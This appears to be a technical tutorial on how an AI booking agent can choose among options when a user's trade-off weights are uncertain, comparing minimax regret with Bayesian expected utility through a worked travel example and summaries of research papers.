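# How an AI agent should act when a person's trade-offs are uncertain

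## Trade-off weights and a worked example

An AI agent that acts for a person often has to give up some of one goal to get more of another. For example, a travel assistant may have to choose between a faster trip and a more comfortable one. The better choice depends on how much the traveller cares about each, and the agent usually has only partial information about that. Researchers study this problem in multi-objective decision making, which covers choices where more than one thing counts, and in preference elicitation, which covers ways to learn what somebody wants from their answers and choices.

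This problem is now practical because companies offer agents that book and buy. Dent (2026), in *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent*, reported on one that can book trips, concert tickets and restaurants. If the user leaves a trade-off open, the agent's choice settles it, and different agents choose very differently. Kireyev (2026), in *PriceBench*, gave 28 language models the same 3,600 hotel-booking tasks. The average price of the rooms they booked ranged across models from $247 to $393 a night, depending on how each model traded price against quality. In *Trip+* (2026), a benchmark for travel-planning agents, even plans that satisfied users' explicit constraints could match their implicit preferences poorly.

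### Objectives, weights and utility

An objective is one of the things on which the agent scores an option, such as speed or comfort, with higher scores always better. Weights are non-negative numbers, one per objective, that sum to 1 and express how much the person cares about each. Linear utility is the weighted sum of an option's scores. For an option x with scores x₁ to xₘ and a person with weights w₁ to wₘ, it is

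u(x, w) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₘxₘ

Each weight is therefore the amount that one extra point on that objective adds to the option's worth, as *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) defines it. With two objectives, a single number is enough, because if the weight on speed is w, the weight on comfort has to be 1 − w.

### The travel options

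Suppose a travel assistant has four ways to get its user to another city, and scores each from 0 to 10 on speed and comfort.

| Option | Speed | Comfort | Utility | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | 10 | 0 | 10w | w is above 5/9 |
| Express train | 6 | 5 | 5 + w | w is between 3/7 and 5/9 |
| Sleeper train | 2 | 8 | 8 − 6w | w is below 3/7 |
| Own car | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 | never |

The formula gives the express train a utility of 6w + 5(1 − w), which simplifies to 5 + w. Each option's utility is a straight line in w, so the best option changes only where two lines cross. The sleeper and the express cross where 8 − 6w = 5 + w, which gives w = 3/7, or about 0.43. The express and the flight cross where 5 + w = 10w, which gives w = 5/9, or about 0.56. At either crossing, the person is indifferent between the two options.

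The express train is best over only about 13% of the range of w, but an agent that prepared only for the extremes would miss it. *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models* (Wang, 2026) gives a similar example with three options that score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.6). At equal weights, the compromise option, (0.6, 0.6), is worth 0.6, while any random mixture of the other two is worth 0.5.

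The car is also a compromise, but no weight makes it the best choice. The best available option is worth least at w = 3/7, where both trains are worth about 5.43, still more than the car's 5.2. No other single option beats the car on both objectives, since the flight and the express are less comfortable and the sleeper is slower, but a mixture does. Taking the sleeper on one trip in ten and the express on the other nine would average 5.6 on speed and 5.3 on comfort. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) shows such a case on a graph, where nothing beats an option outright but its line is never the highest at any weight. The paper calls a collection that contains a best option for every possible weight a convex coverage set. Here it consists of the flight and the two trains.

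The car stays in the example because its utility is 5.2 for every value of w, which is why some cautious rules choose it.

A traveller might also prefer the car without making a mistake. Someone who judges a trip by the worse of its two scores would rate the car at 5.2, the express at 5, the sleeper at 2 and the flight at 0. No set of weights ranks the car first, so a linear utility function cannot describe this person's preferences. Roijers and colleagues give a similar example of a mine owner who prefers a site with some of each mineral to one with more in total, because the mix keeps different clients happy.

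Linear utility remains the usual assumption, partly because the alternatives can take far more questions to learn. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation with Human Values*, prove that if utility can have any increasing shape, finding the best outcome can take a number of questions that grows exponentially with the number of objectives. They also tested the linear assumption by asking people to compare possible results of a heart-allocation system, with the option to explain their answers in writing. Language models that received the answers and explanations predicted choices no more accurately than the fitted linear weights did. This is decent support for linear utility in one setting, but it does not rule out people whose utility is not linear, like the traveller above.

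### From options to policies

Booking a trip can take several steps, and chance events can occur between them. The standard model of such decisions is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward for each step. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In the multi-objective version, the reward is a list of numbers, one per objective.

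A policy, written π, is a rule for what the agent does in each situation. Its value is the list of total scores that it earns on average:

V(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where rₜ is the list of rewards at step t and E stands for the average over everything that chance might do. Under linear utility, the worth of the policy to the person is the weighted sum of the entries of V(π). The agent gets the same answer if it weights the rewards at each step first and adds them up afterwards, because weighted sums and averages can change places.

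Suppose the flight has a free seat three times in four, and the policy is "book the flight if there is a seat, otherwise the express". Ignoring the discount, its expected speed is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 6 = 9, and its expected comfort is 0.25 × 5 = 1.25. To a person with linear utility, this policy is one more option, with scores (9, 1.25). Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2023) treat policies this way in *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback*, and ask the user to compare policies much as they would compare two trips.

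An MDP gives the agent many more options to choose from. With only ten states and three actions in each, there are already 3¹⁰ = 59,049 policies that pick one fixed action per state. In a realistic problem the agent cannot list every policy, so it has to search for a good one. This is routine when the weights are known, because adding up the weighted rewards gives an ordinary MDP with a single reward. That method can fail when utility is non-linear, and Hayes and colleagues then distinguish between a person who cares about the average over many journeys and one who cares how each journey turns out.

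### Uncertainty about the weights

The feasible set, W, contains all the weights consistent with what the person has said or done. At the start, W for the travel example is every w from 0 to 1. If the traveller says they would take the express over the flight, and answers without error, then 5 + w must be greater than 10w, so w must be below 5/9. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) defines the same kind of set for whole reward functions. Limits the user states in advance, answers to questions and observed behaviour can all narrow that set.

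A feasible set carries no information about which of its members are likely. A prior, P(w), does: it is the agent's probability for each possible w before it takes some piece of evidence D into account. The posterior, P(w | D), is the probability afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them:

P(w | D) ∝ P(D | w) × P(w)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and P(D | w) is the probability that a person with weights w would have given that answer or made that choice. If the assistant's prior treats every w from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the sleeper is the best option with probability 3/7, or 43%. After the traveller says they prefer the express to the flight, that probability rises to 77%, even though nobody mentioned the sleeper. The answer rules out the values of w that put the most weight on speed, and the sleeper is the best option for most of the remaining values.

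*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) uses a flight-booking task with this structure. Over five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights, sees which one the user wanted, and updates its probabilities. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The task's weights can be negative, since a higher price is normally a drawback. The travel example avoids negative weights by scoring every feature so that higher is better.

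Regret is the utility lost by a choice compared with the best choice for the person's true weights:

regret(x, w) = max over y of u(y, w) − u(x, w)

Here y ranges over all available options, or all policies in an MDP. At w = 0.5 the express is best, with a utility of 5.5. The car has a regret of 0.3, and the flight and the sleeper each have a regret of 0.5, so a wrong choice loses little utility. At w = 0.9 the flight has a utility of 9 and the sleeper only 2.6, so the sleeper has a regret of 6.4. How much the uncertainty matters therefore depends on both where the true weight might lie and how wide the feasible set is.

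### Why the agent cannot just ask for w

If people could state their weights, the agent would only need to look up the best option in the table. But decision analysts have long found that people are very bad at putting precise numbers on the strength of their preferences, as Regan and Boutilier point out. To take an example from Shao and colleagues, few drivers could say that scenery matters 3 to them, traffic 2 and road surface 1. Roijers and colleagues note that choosing between real alternatives is often easier than weighing hypothetical trade-offs. This is one reason researchers prefer to ask for comparisons.

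The question "How much do you care about speed?" also has no definite answer until the person knows what the scores mean. A traveller who is indifferent between the express and the flight would give up 5 points of comfort for 4 more points of speed, so w is 5/9. If the assistant scored speed from 0 to 100 instead, the gain would be 40 points, and the same traveller would have a w of 1/9. The UK government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024) tells analysts to set weights by the difference between the best and worst options on each objective, and by how much that difference matters. It gives the example of a family buying a car, who may rate safety as highly important but should give it a low weight in that decision if all the cars on their list are about equally safe.

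Asking a person to compare options avoids asking them for numbers, but the answers are noisy, especially when two options are nearly equal in worth. Zilberstein and colleagues allow for this with a margin of error, δ. If a traveller picks the express over the flight, that then shows only that the express is not worse by more than δ. With a δ of half a point, the upper limit on w rises from 0.56 to about 0.61.

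Answering questions also takes up the person's attention. The heart-allocation study needed roughly 40 comparisons per participant. That seems reasonable for a policy that decides who receives a donor heart, but hardly anyone would answer 40 questions to book one trip.

Even perfectly consistent choices show only the ratios between weights. Doubling every weight doubles every utility and leaves the ranking unchanged, so the convention that weights sum to 1 doesn't affect which option is best. If this traveller prefers the express to the flight, we learn only that a point of speed is worth less than 1.25 points of comfort to them. Kireyev met the same issue when estimating the preferences of the hotel-booking models. A model that chose very consistently got large estimated weights on both price and quality, whichever it favoured. Kireyev could compare the models only after dividing one weight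 by the other. The resulting ratios implied that, for one more point of review score on a $250 room, a model would pay between $68 and $1,071, depending on the model.

### Three ways to act

The agent therefore usually has to act while several values of w remain possible. One approach is minimax regret, which picks the option whose largest regret over the feasible set is smallest. It needs no prior and limits how much the person can lose.

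An agent that maximizes Bayesian expected utility instead averages each option's utility over the possible weights, using its current probabilities for those weights, and picks the option with the highest average.

A third approach is to train a weight-conditioned policy, a single policy that takes the weights as an input and changes its behaviour to match. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), for example, the input is a line of text at the start of a language model's prompt that gives each objective a percentage. The user can change the percentages without retraining the model. Somebody still has to choose the percentages, so an agent with such a policy may need one of the other two approaches as well.

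## Choosing by minimax regret

The definition of minimax regret has three stages, and it starts from the regret of each option, regret(x, w). The maximum regret of x is its largest regret over the feasible set W:

MR(x, W) = max over w in W of regret(x, w)

The minimax regret is the lowest maximum regret that any option achieves:

MMR(W) = min over x of MR(x, W)

The agent chooses an option that reaches this minimum.

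The rule dates from Savage (1951), in *The Theory of Statistical Decision*. The statistician Abraham Wald had proposed choosing the act whose worst result is least bad. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, instead considers each act's worst loss compared with the best act available. He did not think anyone could defend the rule as right in every case, and in the preface to the 1972 edition he listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.

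### The rule in the travel example

Suppose the travel assistant hasn't asked the traveller anything, so w, the weight on speed, could be anywhere from 0 to 1. If the traveller cares only about comfort (w = 0), the sleeper is best, with a utility of 8. If they care only about speed (w = 1), the flight is best, with a utility of 10.

| Option | Regret at w = 0 | Regret at w = 1 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
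| Flight | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Express train | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Sleeper train | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Own car | 2.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

The express train has the lowest maximum regret, so the assistant books it.

The table leaves out every value of w between 0 and 1, but including them wouldn't change the last column. The utility of the best available option is the highest of four straight lines, so its slope never decreases as w rises: it goes from −6 (sleeper) to 1 (express) to 10 (flight). An option's regret is this utility minus the option's own straight line, so the slope of the regret never decreases either, and its maximum is at w = 0 or w = 1. The regret of the express, for instance, falls from 3 at w = 0 to zero at w = 3/7, stays there until w = 5/9, and then climbs to 4 at w = 1. With more than two objectives, the worst case lies at a corner of the feasible set of weights for the same reason. If nothing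 is known about the person, the corners are the cases in which a single objective has all the weight.

An agent that can choose at random does slightly better. If it books the flight with probability p and the express otherwise, its average regret is 3 + 5p at w = 0 and 4 − 4p at w = 1. Both equal 32/9, or about 3.56, when p = 1/9. The express has its highest regret when the traveller cares only about speed, and occasionally booking the flight reduces that regret.

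However, 32/9 is an average over the random draw. A traveller who cares only about comfort and draws the flight still loses 8. The mixture makes some sense for someone who takes many trips, but for a single trip many people would presumably prefer to be certain of losing no more than 4.

### What the rule guarantees

If the chosen option has a maximum regret of δ, no other option is worth more than δ extra to the person, whichever weights in W are theirs. Regan and Boutilier give the same guarantee for policies, where it applies to expected value and not to the outcome of each journey. δ also limits the expected loss under any prior over W, since an average can't exceed a maximum.

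The guarantee assumes that utility is linear and that the person's true weights are in W. If a traveller answers a question carelessly, the agent may rule out their true weights, and then the bound no longer applies.

Minimax regret can't rise when correct information shrinks the feasible set, because no new bad case appears, as Wang and Boutilier note in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion* (2003). Suppose the traveller says they would take the express over the flight, so that w is at most 5/9. The flight's maximum regret is still 8, but the express's falls to 3, the car's to 2.8 and the sleeper's to 0.89. The assistant should now book the sleeper, and this one answer has cut minimax regret from 4 to 0.89.

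### Computing the choice

With a short list of options, the agent can take each ordered pair and find the weights at which the second option's utility exceeds the first's by the most. Utility and the limits that a person's answers place on the weights are both linear, so each comparison is a linear program, which means maximizing a linear expression under linear constraints. Standard software solves these quickly. For the express against the flight, the program maximizes 10w − (5 + w), or 9w − 5, and gets 4 at w = 1. The sleeper beats the express by at most 3 and the car beats it by at most 0.2, so the maximum regret of the express is 4. Wang and Boutilier use one linear program per ordered pair, which makes 12 for the four travel options.

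This approach fails when the options are combinations of many features. In *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006) studied a car-rental problem with 26 attributes and about 62 billion possible configurations. They assumed a customer's utility is the sum of 36 functions, each depending on at most five attributes. That left 435 unknown numbers, each with an upper and a lower limit.

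Their method, constraint generation, avoids comparing every pair of configurations. The program first finds the configuration with the lowest maximum regret against a short list of rivals. It then searches all configurations for the rival that would cause the most regret for that choice, adds it to the list and starts again. It stops when the search finds no rival that would cause more regret than those already on the list. With limits the researchers set by hand, the car-rental problem took 15 seconds and needed 63 rivals. A house-buying problem with about 48 million configurations took half a second and needed seven.

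The program can also stop early, which matters if a customer is waiting. The short list gives a lower limit on the minimax regret, because it leaves out some rivals. The full search gives an upper limit, because the agent can always keep its current choice. In the tests, the lower limit rose quickly at first and then levelled off, so an interrupted calculation was often nearly right.

### Finding a policy

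In an MDP the options are policies, and Regan and Boutilier use the same kind of loop to choose among them. They allow the reward r(s, a) for each action a in each state s to be uncertain within limits. They describe a policy by its visitation frequencies f(s, a), the total discounted probability that the agent is in state s and takes action a. The policy's value is the sum of r(s, a) × f(s, a) over all states and actions, so it is linear in f for a given r.

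The calculation works like a game against an imaginary adversary:

1. A linear program, called the master problem, proposes the policy with the lowest maximum regret against the reward functions and rival policies collected so far.
2. The adversary's problem searches the whole feasible set for the reward function and rival policy that make the proposed policy lose the most.
3. If that loss is larger than the master problem allowed for, the new pair joins the collection and the loop repeats. Otherwise the proposed policy is the answer.

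The travel example, with random choices allowed, takes two rounds. Suppose the collection starts with only one pair, w = 1 and the flight as the rival. Solving the master problem gives the flight, which has no regret for that pair. The adversary then returns w = 0 and the sleeper, against which the flight has a regret of 8. With both pairs in the collection, solving the master problem gives a mixture of one-ninth flight and eight-ninths express, with a regret of 32/9. No other pair gives this mixture a higher regret, so the loop stops.

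Nearly all the computing time goes into the adversary's problem. The adversary chooses a reward function and a policy together, and the value it tries to maximize multiplies the two. Regan and Boutilier turn this into a mixed integer program with a yes-or-no variable for every action in every state. Such programs can take very long to solve, and in Regan and Boutilier's tests the exact method was practical only for small MDPs. Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, cite a proof that the problem is NP-hard, so a method that is fast in every case is unlikely to exist.

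One shortcut is to let the yes-or-no variables take fractional values, which leaves an ordinary linear program. Regan and Boutilier found that this relaxation changed the computed minimax regret by well under 10% on average, and the error in the adversary's step did not grow with the size of the MDP. It also let them solve a problem with 90 states and 10 actions in under three seconds. But the relaxed adversary can miss the most damaging reward function, and the loop may then return a bound lower than the true one. An agent that needs the guarantee should therefore run the exact search at least once at the end.

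Another approach is to list the nondominated policies in advance. A policy is nondominated if it is the best one for some feasible reward function. The flight and the two trains are each best for some w, but the car never is. The adversary's rival is always a nondominated policy. For a fixed rival, only the reward function is unknown, and the agent can find the worst one by solving a linear program. It solves one for each nondominated policy and takes the largest regret.

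Listing the nondominated policies is the slow part. An earlier algorithm by Regan and Boutilier searches for reward functions at which a small change to a known policy beats everything on the list, and each search takes longer as the list grows. Oh and Kim's algorithm uses the fact that each nondominated policy is best in one region of the space of reward functions, just as the express is best between w = 3/7 and w = 5/9. It works out the borders of one region, crosses each border into the next, and continues until it has visited every region. Its running time grows only in proportion to the number of nondominated policies, though that number can be very large. In their experiments, it was orders of magnitude faster than the earlier algorithm.

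An agent that is unsure only about the weights on a few objectives often has a much easier problem. An MDP with ten states and five actions has 50 separate rewards, and if each has its own upper and lower limit, the feasible set has 2⁵⁰ corners, over a quadrillion. With three objectives and no information about their weights, the set of possible weights has only three corners. The agent can solve an ordinary MDP at each corner to find the best achievable value there, then solve a single linear program to find the policy, possibly a randomized one, that minimizes the largest shortfall from those values. The person's answers usually add only a few corners.

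### Adding an option can change the choice

Suppose the assistant finds a fifth option, a cruise that scores 0 for speed and 12 for comfort, which is above the original top mark of 10. At w = 0, the best available utility rises from 8 to 12, so the regret of every other option at that weight rises by 4.

| Option | Regret at w = 0 | Regret at w = 1 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | 12 | 0 | 12 |
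| Express train | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Sleeper train | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Own car | 6.8 | 4.8 | 6.8 |
| Cruise | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The assistant now chooses the car, although nothing about the car, the express or the traveller has changed. Before the cruise was added, the worst case for both the car and the express was a traveller who cares only about speed, so the assistant preferred the express, which is faster. With the cruise on the list, their worst case is a traveller who cares only about comfort, so it prefers the car, which is slightly more comfortable.

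Savage discusses this objection, which the statistician Herman Chernoff raised. He compares the rule's behaviour to telling a butcher that, since there are geese, you will have a duck instead of a chicken. He accepts that a rule with this property can't be picking out the best act, but says nobody claims it does. He sees it as a rule of thumb for cases where "best" has no usable meaning because the person choosing has no clear probabilities. He adds that a committee about to agree on chicken might quite sensibly compromise on duck after learning that goose is also available.

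The comparison with a committee fits an agent with uncertain weights fairly well, since each possible w is like a member with its own preferences. But a booking site that controls the list of options could still steer the agent to a different product by adding one that the agent would never book.

If the assistant can choose at random, it does not need the car. With the cruise available, the best mixture is the express with probability 10/13 and the cruise with probability 3/13, which has a maximum regret of about 5.4. The choice still depends on the menu, because adding the cruise removes the flight from the mixture.

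### Changing a scale can change the choice

The units the agent uses to score each objective also matter. Suppose the assistant scores speed on a different scale without changing the options' relative speeds, and again knows nothing about w. The table gives each option's maximum regret.

| Top of speed scale | Flight | Express | Sleeper | Car | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 2.4 | 2.8 | Sleeper |
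| 5 | 8 | 3 | 4 | 2.8 | Car |
| 10 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 4.8 | Express |
| 100 | 8 | 40 | 80 | 48 | Flight |

Each of the four options wins on one of the scales. If the assistant knew the traveller's weights, changing the scale could not change the winner, because the weight on speed would adjust to the new units. But an assistant that knows nothing about the weights uses the range from 0 to 1 on every scale. The regret at w = 1 is measured in speed points, so stretching the speed scale makes mistakes about speed look larger.

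Wilson's *On the Variation of Max Regret with Respect to the Scaling* (2023) gives an example of a firm choosing between two versions of a product, scored on reputation and profit per unit. When profit is measured in euros, the versions have maximum regrets of 4 and 1, so the rule favours the second. Measuring profit in cents changes the maximum regrets to about 19 and 100, so the rule favours the first.

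One remedy is to put all objectives on a common scale, for example by dividing each by the difference between its best and worst scores. Wilson points out that there are many reasonable ways to do this. An analyst could divide by the standard deviation instead, leave out extreme options, or take the range from past data. Adding one very poor option can also change the range, and therefore which option is chosen.

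Wilson's own solution is to check how much the scale matters. If the agent divides the scores on each objective i by a number σᵢ, the regret at each corner w of the old feasible set becomes

regret(x, w) / (w₁σ₁ + w₂σ₂ + … + wₘσₘ)

The agent can therefore work out the maximum regret for a range of scales from the regrets it already has. In the travel example, the agent still chooses the express as long as the top of the speed scale is between 6.25 and 20. If every scale that seems reasonable falls in that range, the agent can book the express with some confidence. If not, it has good reason to ask the traveller a question.

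### Ignoring probabilities

Many people's main objection to minimax regret is that it ignores how likely each case is. Even if 99 travellers in 100 preferred the sleeper, an agent using this rule would book the express until the traveller's answers ruled out some of the cases. Savage's example is an even-money bet, offered in the 1950s, that American cars would stop using internal combustion engines by 1970. Under minimax regret, someone offered the bet should toss a coin to decide whether to accept, though almost anyone would have thought it a bad bet.

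Under this rule, doing better outside the worst case also doesn't count in an option's favor. Savage gives the example of estimating how often a coin lands heads from a very large number of tosses. The estimate with the lowest maximum loss beats the ordinary one, the observed share of heads, by at most 0.64%, and only when the coin is almost fair. The ordinary estimate is better if the true probability of heads is 0.04 or more away from one half, and most people would use it.

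Boutilier and colleagues reply that an agent often has no probabilities worth using. A sensible prior over the preferences of a wide range of users is hard to construct, and upper and lower limits are usually much easier to obtain. They also report that some clients in procurement, where companies buy from competing suppliers, want a firm limit on how much money they could lose by not choosing the best option. A choice that is good on average can still turn out badly for a particular client. They argue that the rule's caution matters less if the agent can ask questions, because a few answers often bring the maximum regret close to zero.

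This fits Savage's view that the rule is reasonable when the minimax regret is small compared with what a person could lose by choosing other serious options. Someone who chose by the rule could then tell a critic that they could lose only a small amount, and the critic could not say the same of the alternative. By that test, the case for the rule is weak at the start of the travel example, where the bound is 4, which is large on a ten-point scale. The case is much stronger after one answer, when the bound is 0.89.

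That defence relies on answers that rule some weights out. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (Lim and Park, 2026) shows how minimax regret can go wrong when evidence is noisy. If every possible answer could come from any possible w, no answer removes anything from the feasible set, so an agent that applied minimax regret afresh after each answer would never learn anything. It could instead plan in advance how to respond to each answer, and choose the plan with the lowest maximum regret. But the paper shows that someone who does this may want to abandon the plan once the evidence arrives. Lim and Park compare this to a drug regulator that publishes its conditions for approval, receives trial data that meet them all, and rejects the drug anyway.

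### Training agents by minimax regret

Researchers have also used minimax regret to train agents when the uncertainty is about the situations an agent will meet rather than about weights. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a failure in which an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. For example, a simulated mouse trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner may learn to go to that corner and ignore cheese elsewhere.

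Training for the highest average reward may not correct this. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in only one maze in 1,000. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.001 on average, which training may not detect. An adversary that looks for high regret would pick those mazes, where the mouse could lose up to 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy's maximum regret is within a small margin of the lowest possible, the policy performs within the same margin of the best policy on any mix of mazes it later meets.

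The researchers tested this in three sets of computer-generated mazes. In the first, the cheese was usually in the corner. In the second, it was usually on a dish, so the mouse might learn to look for the dish instead. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests. Keys were usually scarce, so it might learn to collect more than it needed. The researchers varied the share of training mazes that separated the true goal from the false one, from one in 100,000 to one in ten. They then tested the agents only on mazes that separated the two.

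The researchers compared ordinary training on randomly drawn mazes with two methods that favour mazes with high regret. PLR stores such mazes and replays them, and ACCEL also creates new mazes by making small random changes to stored ones. To estimate regret, both methods need an estimate of the best possible score in each maze. The researchers tried using the highest score the agent had achieved there, and also the exact best score, calculated by a separate program that solved the maze.

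With ordinary training, the agents pursued the wrong goal in the corner and key mazes unless at least about 10% of the training mazes separated the goals. In the dish mazes, 1% was enough. The regret-based methods usually needed far fewer such mazes. In the corner mazes, all of them worked at 1%. ACCEL with exact regret worked in all three sets even when only one training maze in 100,000 separated the goals.

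Their weak point was the estimate of regret. In the key mazes, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training. If an agent has never done well in a maze, its highest score there is low, so its estimated regret is small and the method skips the mazes that matter most. Most of the regret-based methods also struggled when mazes that separated the goals were very rare, and all of them failed when there were none, because they could only replay mazes they had already seen. In a further test, ACCEL could prevent the failure even then, if its random changes could turn a maze that didn't separate the goals into one that did.

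These results are good evidence that regret is a useful training signal, but the travel assistant's problem is different. The mouse can see where the cheese is, so one policy can do well in every maze and the lowest possible maximum regret is zero. The assistant can't see w, so its maximum regret stays at 4, or 32/9 with random choices, until it learns more about the traveller. The experiments also assume that the designers' reward is correct even in the rare mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave to future work the case where the true goal in those mazes is uncertain.

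## Choosing by expected utility over possible weights

The Bayesian approach averages over the possible weights instead of guarding against the worst case. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, applied it to decisions about prenatal tests. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, extended it to people who sometimes answer wrongly. The agent starts with a prior, possibly based on earlier users' preferences, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each answer. The update requires a noise model, an assumption about how likely a person with given weights is to answer wrongly. The agent then chooses the option x with the highest expected utility, E[u(x, w)], where E now stands for the average over the posterior.

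Boutilier's noise model gives each type of question a fixed error rate. A common alternative is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that someone picks x over y depends on how much better x is for them:

P(x over y | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(u(y, w) − u(x, w)))

Under this model, people make mistakes most often when two options are nearly equal. This fits Chajewska and colleagues' description of real answers better than a fixed error rate does.

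### Only the mean weight matters

With linear utility and no further questions to ask, the agent needs only the average of each weight. The proof takes two lines:

E[u(x, w)] = E[w₁x₁ + … + wₘxₘ]

= E[w₁]x₁ + … + E[wₘ]xₘ = u(x, E[w])

The agent therefore books whatever would be best for a person whose weights were exactly the averages. The same holds for policies in an MDP, as long as the agent learns nothing more about the person while acting.

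If the travel assistant's prior treats every w from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the mean is 0.5. The express is then worth 5.5, the car 5.2, and the flight and the sleeper 5 each, so the assistant books the express. It would do the same if it knew that w was 0.5, or if it thought the traveller was equally likely to care only about speed or only about comfort. In that last case, the express is not the best option for either possible traveller. It is worth 3 less than the best option to one and 4 less to the other, but the flight or the sleeper would be worth 8 less to the traveller it didn't suit.

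The width of the uncertainty doesn't affect the choice, but it affects how much the person stands to lose. The expected regret of the express is zero if w is certainly 0.5, about 1.5 under the uniform prior, and 3.5 if w is either 0 or 1. An agent that can still ask a question should take the width into account, because it affects the expected value of information. So should an agent that cares about bad cases as well as the average, for example by using conditional value at risk (CVaR).

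No prior can make the car the best choice, because no value of w does. Under minimax regret, adding the cruise made the assistant switch from the express to the car. Under the uniform prior, the cruise has an expected utility of 6, so an assistant that maximizes expected utility would book the cruise. A new option can become the best choice, but it can't change the order of the old ones, because each option's expected utility doesn't depend on the other options.

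### Using an answer that may be wrong

Suppose the traveller says they prefer the flight to the sleeper. That is true of anyone with w above 0.5. If such answers are right 90% of the time, the probability that w is in the upper half of the range rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The average w is 0.75 in the upper half and 0.25 in the lower half, so the new mean is

0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70

| Option | Expected utility before | Expected utility after | Maximum regret |
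|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | 5 | 7.0 | 8 |
| Express train | 5.5 | 5.7 | 4 |
| Sleeper train | 5 | 3.8 | 8 |
| Own car | 5.2 | 5.2 | 4.8 |

The assistant now books the flight. The flight's maximum regret is still 8, because a traveller who cares only about comfort might have given the wrong answer. The assistant accepts that risk because the flight's average regret over the posterior is only about 0.43.

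An agent that applies minimax regret to a feasible set must either trust the answer fully or ignore it. If it trusts the answer, it rules out every w below 0.5 and books the flight, with a calculated maximum regret of 0.5, but the real loss could be 8 if the traveller answered by mistake. If it ignores the answer because it might be wrong, it books the express, as it would have done without asking. Adding a margin of error moves the limit on w slightly, which allows for errors when the options are nearly tied but not for careless mistakes.

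The agent could also plan its response to each possible answer before it asks. If it plans to choose whichever option the person says they prefer, the flight or the sleeper, its maximum regret is 0.8, averaged over possible slips. But the agent needs an error rate to calculate that figure, as the Bayesian agent does.

The exact error rate makes little difference here, because the flight is the better choice if such answers are right more than about 61% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model gives a mean of 0.74, which also favours the flight. If the assistant asks again and gets the opposite answer, the two answers cancel out under a fixed error rate, so the assistant returns to its prior and chooses the express.

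### Averages need a common unit

Averaging over weights assumes that a point of utility means the same thing for every possible traveller. Boutilier notes in a footnote that the average makes sense only under such assumptions, and suggests that readers concerned about this think of utility as money.

The convention that weights sum to 1 can now change the choice. Suppose w is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. The mean is 0.5, so the assistant books the express. Now suppose it measures utility in points of comfort instead, so that the weight on comfort is always 1. The weight on speed is then either 0.25 or 4, with a mean of 2.125. The flight is worth 21.25 on average and the express 17.75, so the assistant books the flight. Each possible traveller still has the same preferences, but the new unit counts the gains of the one who cares more about speed four times as heavily relative to the other's.

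Choosing with a uniform prior, like minimax regret, depends on the scale used to score each objective. If the assistant scored speed out of 100 and still treated every w from 0 to 1 as equally likely, it would book the flight. A prior based on real trade-offs does better because the agent can convert it when the units change. If earlier travellers typically gave up 5 points of comfort for 4 of speed, the agent can restate that trade-off on the new scale.

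### Where the two rules meet

Minimax regret uses no prior, but when the agent can randomize among options, the minimax-regret choice also maximizes expected utility under a particular prior. In the travel example, that prior puts probability 5/9 on w = 1 and 4/9 on w = 0.

The mean of w is then 5/9, where the flight and the express tie at 50/9, or about 5.56. An agent that knew each traveller's weights would average 5/9 × 10 + 4/9 × 8 = 82/9. The flight, the express and any mixture of the two therefore have an expected regret of 82/9 − 50/9 = 32/9, and the other options have higher expected regret. The minimax regret choice is one of these mixtures, since it books the flight with probability 1/9 and the express otherwise.

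It follows from the same figures that the mixture is the minimax regret choice. Every option and mixture has an expected regret of at least 32/9 under this prior. Maximum regret can't be lower than expected regret, so it is also at least 32/9 for each of them, and for this mixture it is exactly 32/9. The mixture's expected regret is therefore at most 32/9 under every other prior, so no prior is worse for the agent than this one.

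Lim and Park describe the general case as a game in which nature picks the prior and the agent picks the decision rule. If the game has an equilibrium, the agent's minimax regret rule maximizes expected utility under nature's choice, which statisticians call a least favourable prior. Lim and Park stress that this prior need not match anyone's beliefs, since it depends on the options available. In the travel example, adding the cruise changes the prior's probability of w = 1 from 5/9 to 7/13, even though the assistant has learned nothing new about its user.

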